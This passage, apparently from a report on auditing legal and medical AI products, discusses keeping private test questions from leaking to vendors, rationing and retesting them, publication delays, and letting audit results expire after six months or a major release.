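Any question sent to a vendor's server is at some risk of being stored, even if the auditor never publishes it. Vendors can promise to store nothing, as Wu and colleagues asked them to, but outsiders can't easily verify that a vendor has kept that promise.

Comparing scores on public and private questions, as NOHARM did, is a partial check. Systems' scores on its public and private cases correlated at 0.95. But this check would fail if a vendor had collected the private cases too.

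The safer method is to treat private questions as a limited supply. An auditor with 1,000 could use 200 in each test, then publish them with the answers. The supply would last five tests, and readers would eventually see all the evidence. Because each test would use different questions, however, a change in a product's score could partly reflect an easier or harder set. Repeating 50 old questions each time would help show how much of the change came from the questions.

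### Results that are out of date on publication

The delay before publication varies a lot between audits. The Stanford team published its Westlaw results three days after the last question, and Feng and colleagues published about a week after the last rating. Vals AI took twelve weeks. The New York University team collected its answers to the hospital questions in February 2026 and published in June, after peer review.

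Publishing quickly has drawbacks. Feng and colleagues could move quickly partly because OpenEvidence ran the survey for them. Peer review slowed the New York University team, but the referees' objections led it to add the hospital questions, which produced the best evidence in the study. A sensible compromise is to post the results immediately with the test dates and revise them after review, as Wu and colleagues are doing.

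A small retest can show whether an old result still roughly holds. Suppose the Stanford team tested the current version of Lexis+ AI on the 101 questions in the private half of its dataset. By the usual sample-size formula, the retest would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hallucination rate from 17% to about 5%, or a rise to about 34%. It would often miss smaller changes, so it can't replace a full audit.

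The results could expire six months after the last test question or at the vendor's next major release, whichever comes first. Six months is a judgment call, but OpenEvidence introduced new models about three months after the June study, so a year would be too long. Vendors would have to announce major releases for the rule to work, and some would be tempted to call every change minor. But they would also have a reason to cooperate, because they could keep advertising a good result only by inviting the testers back.
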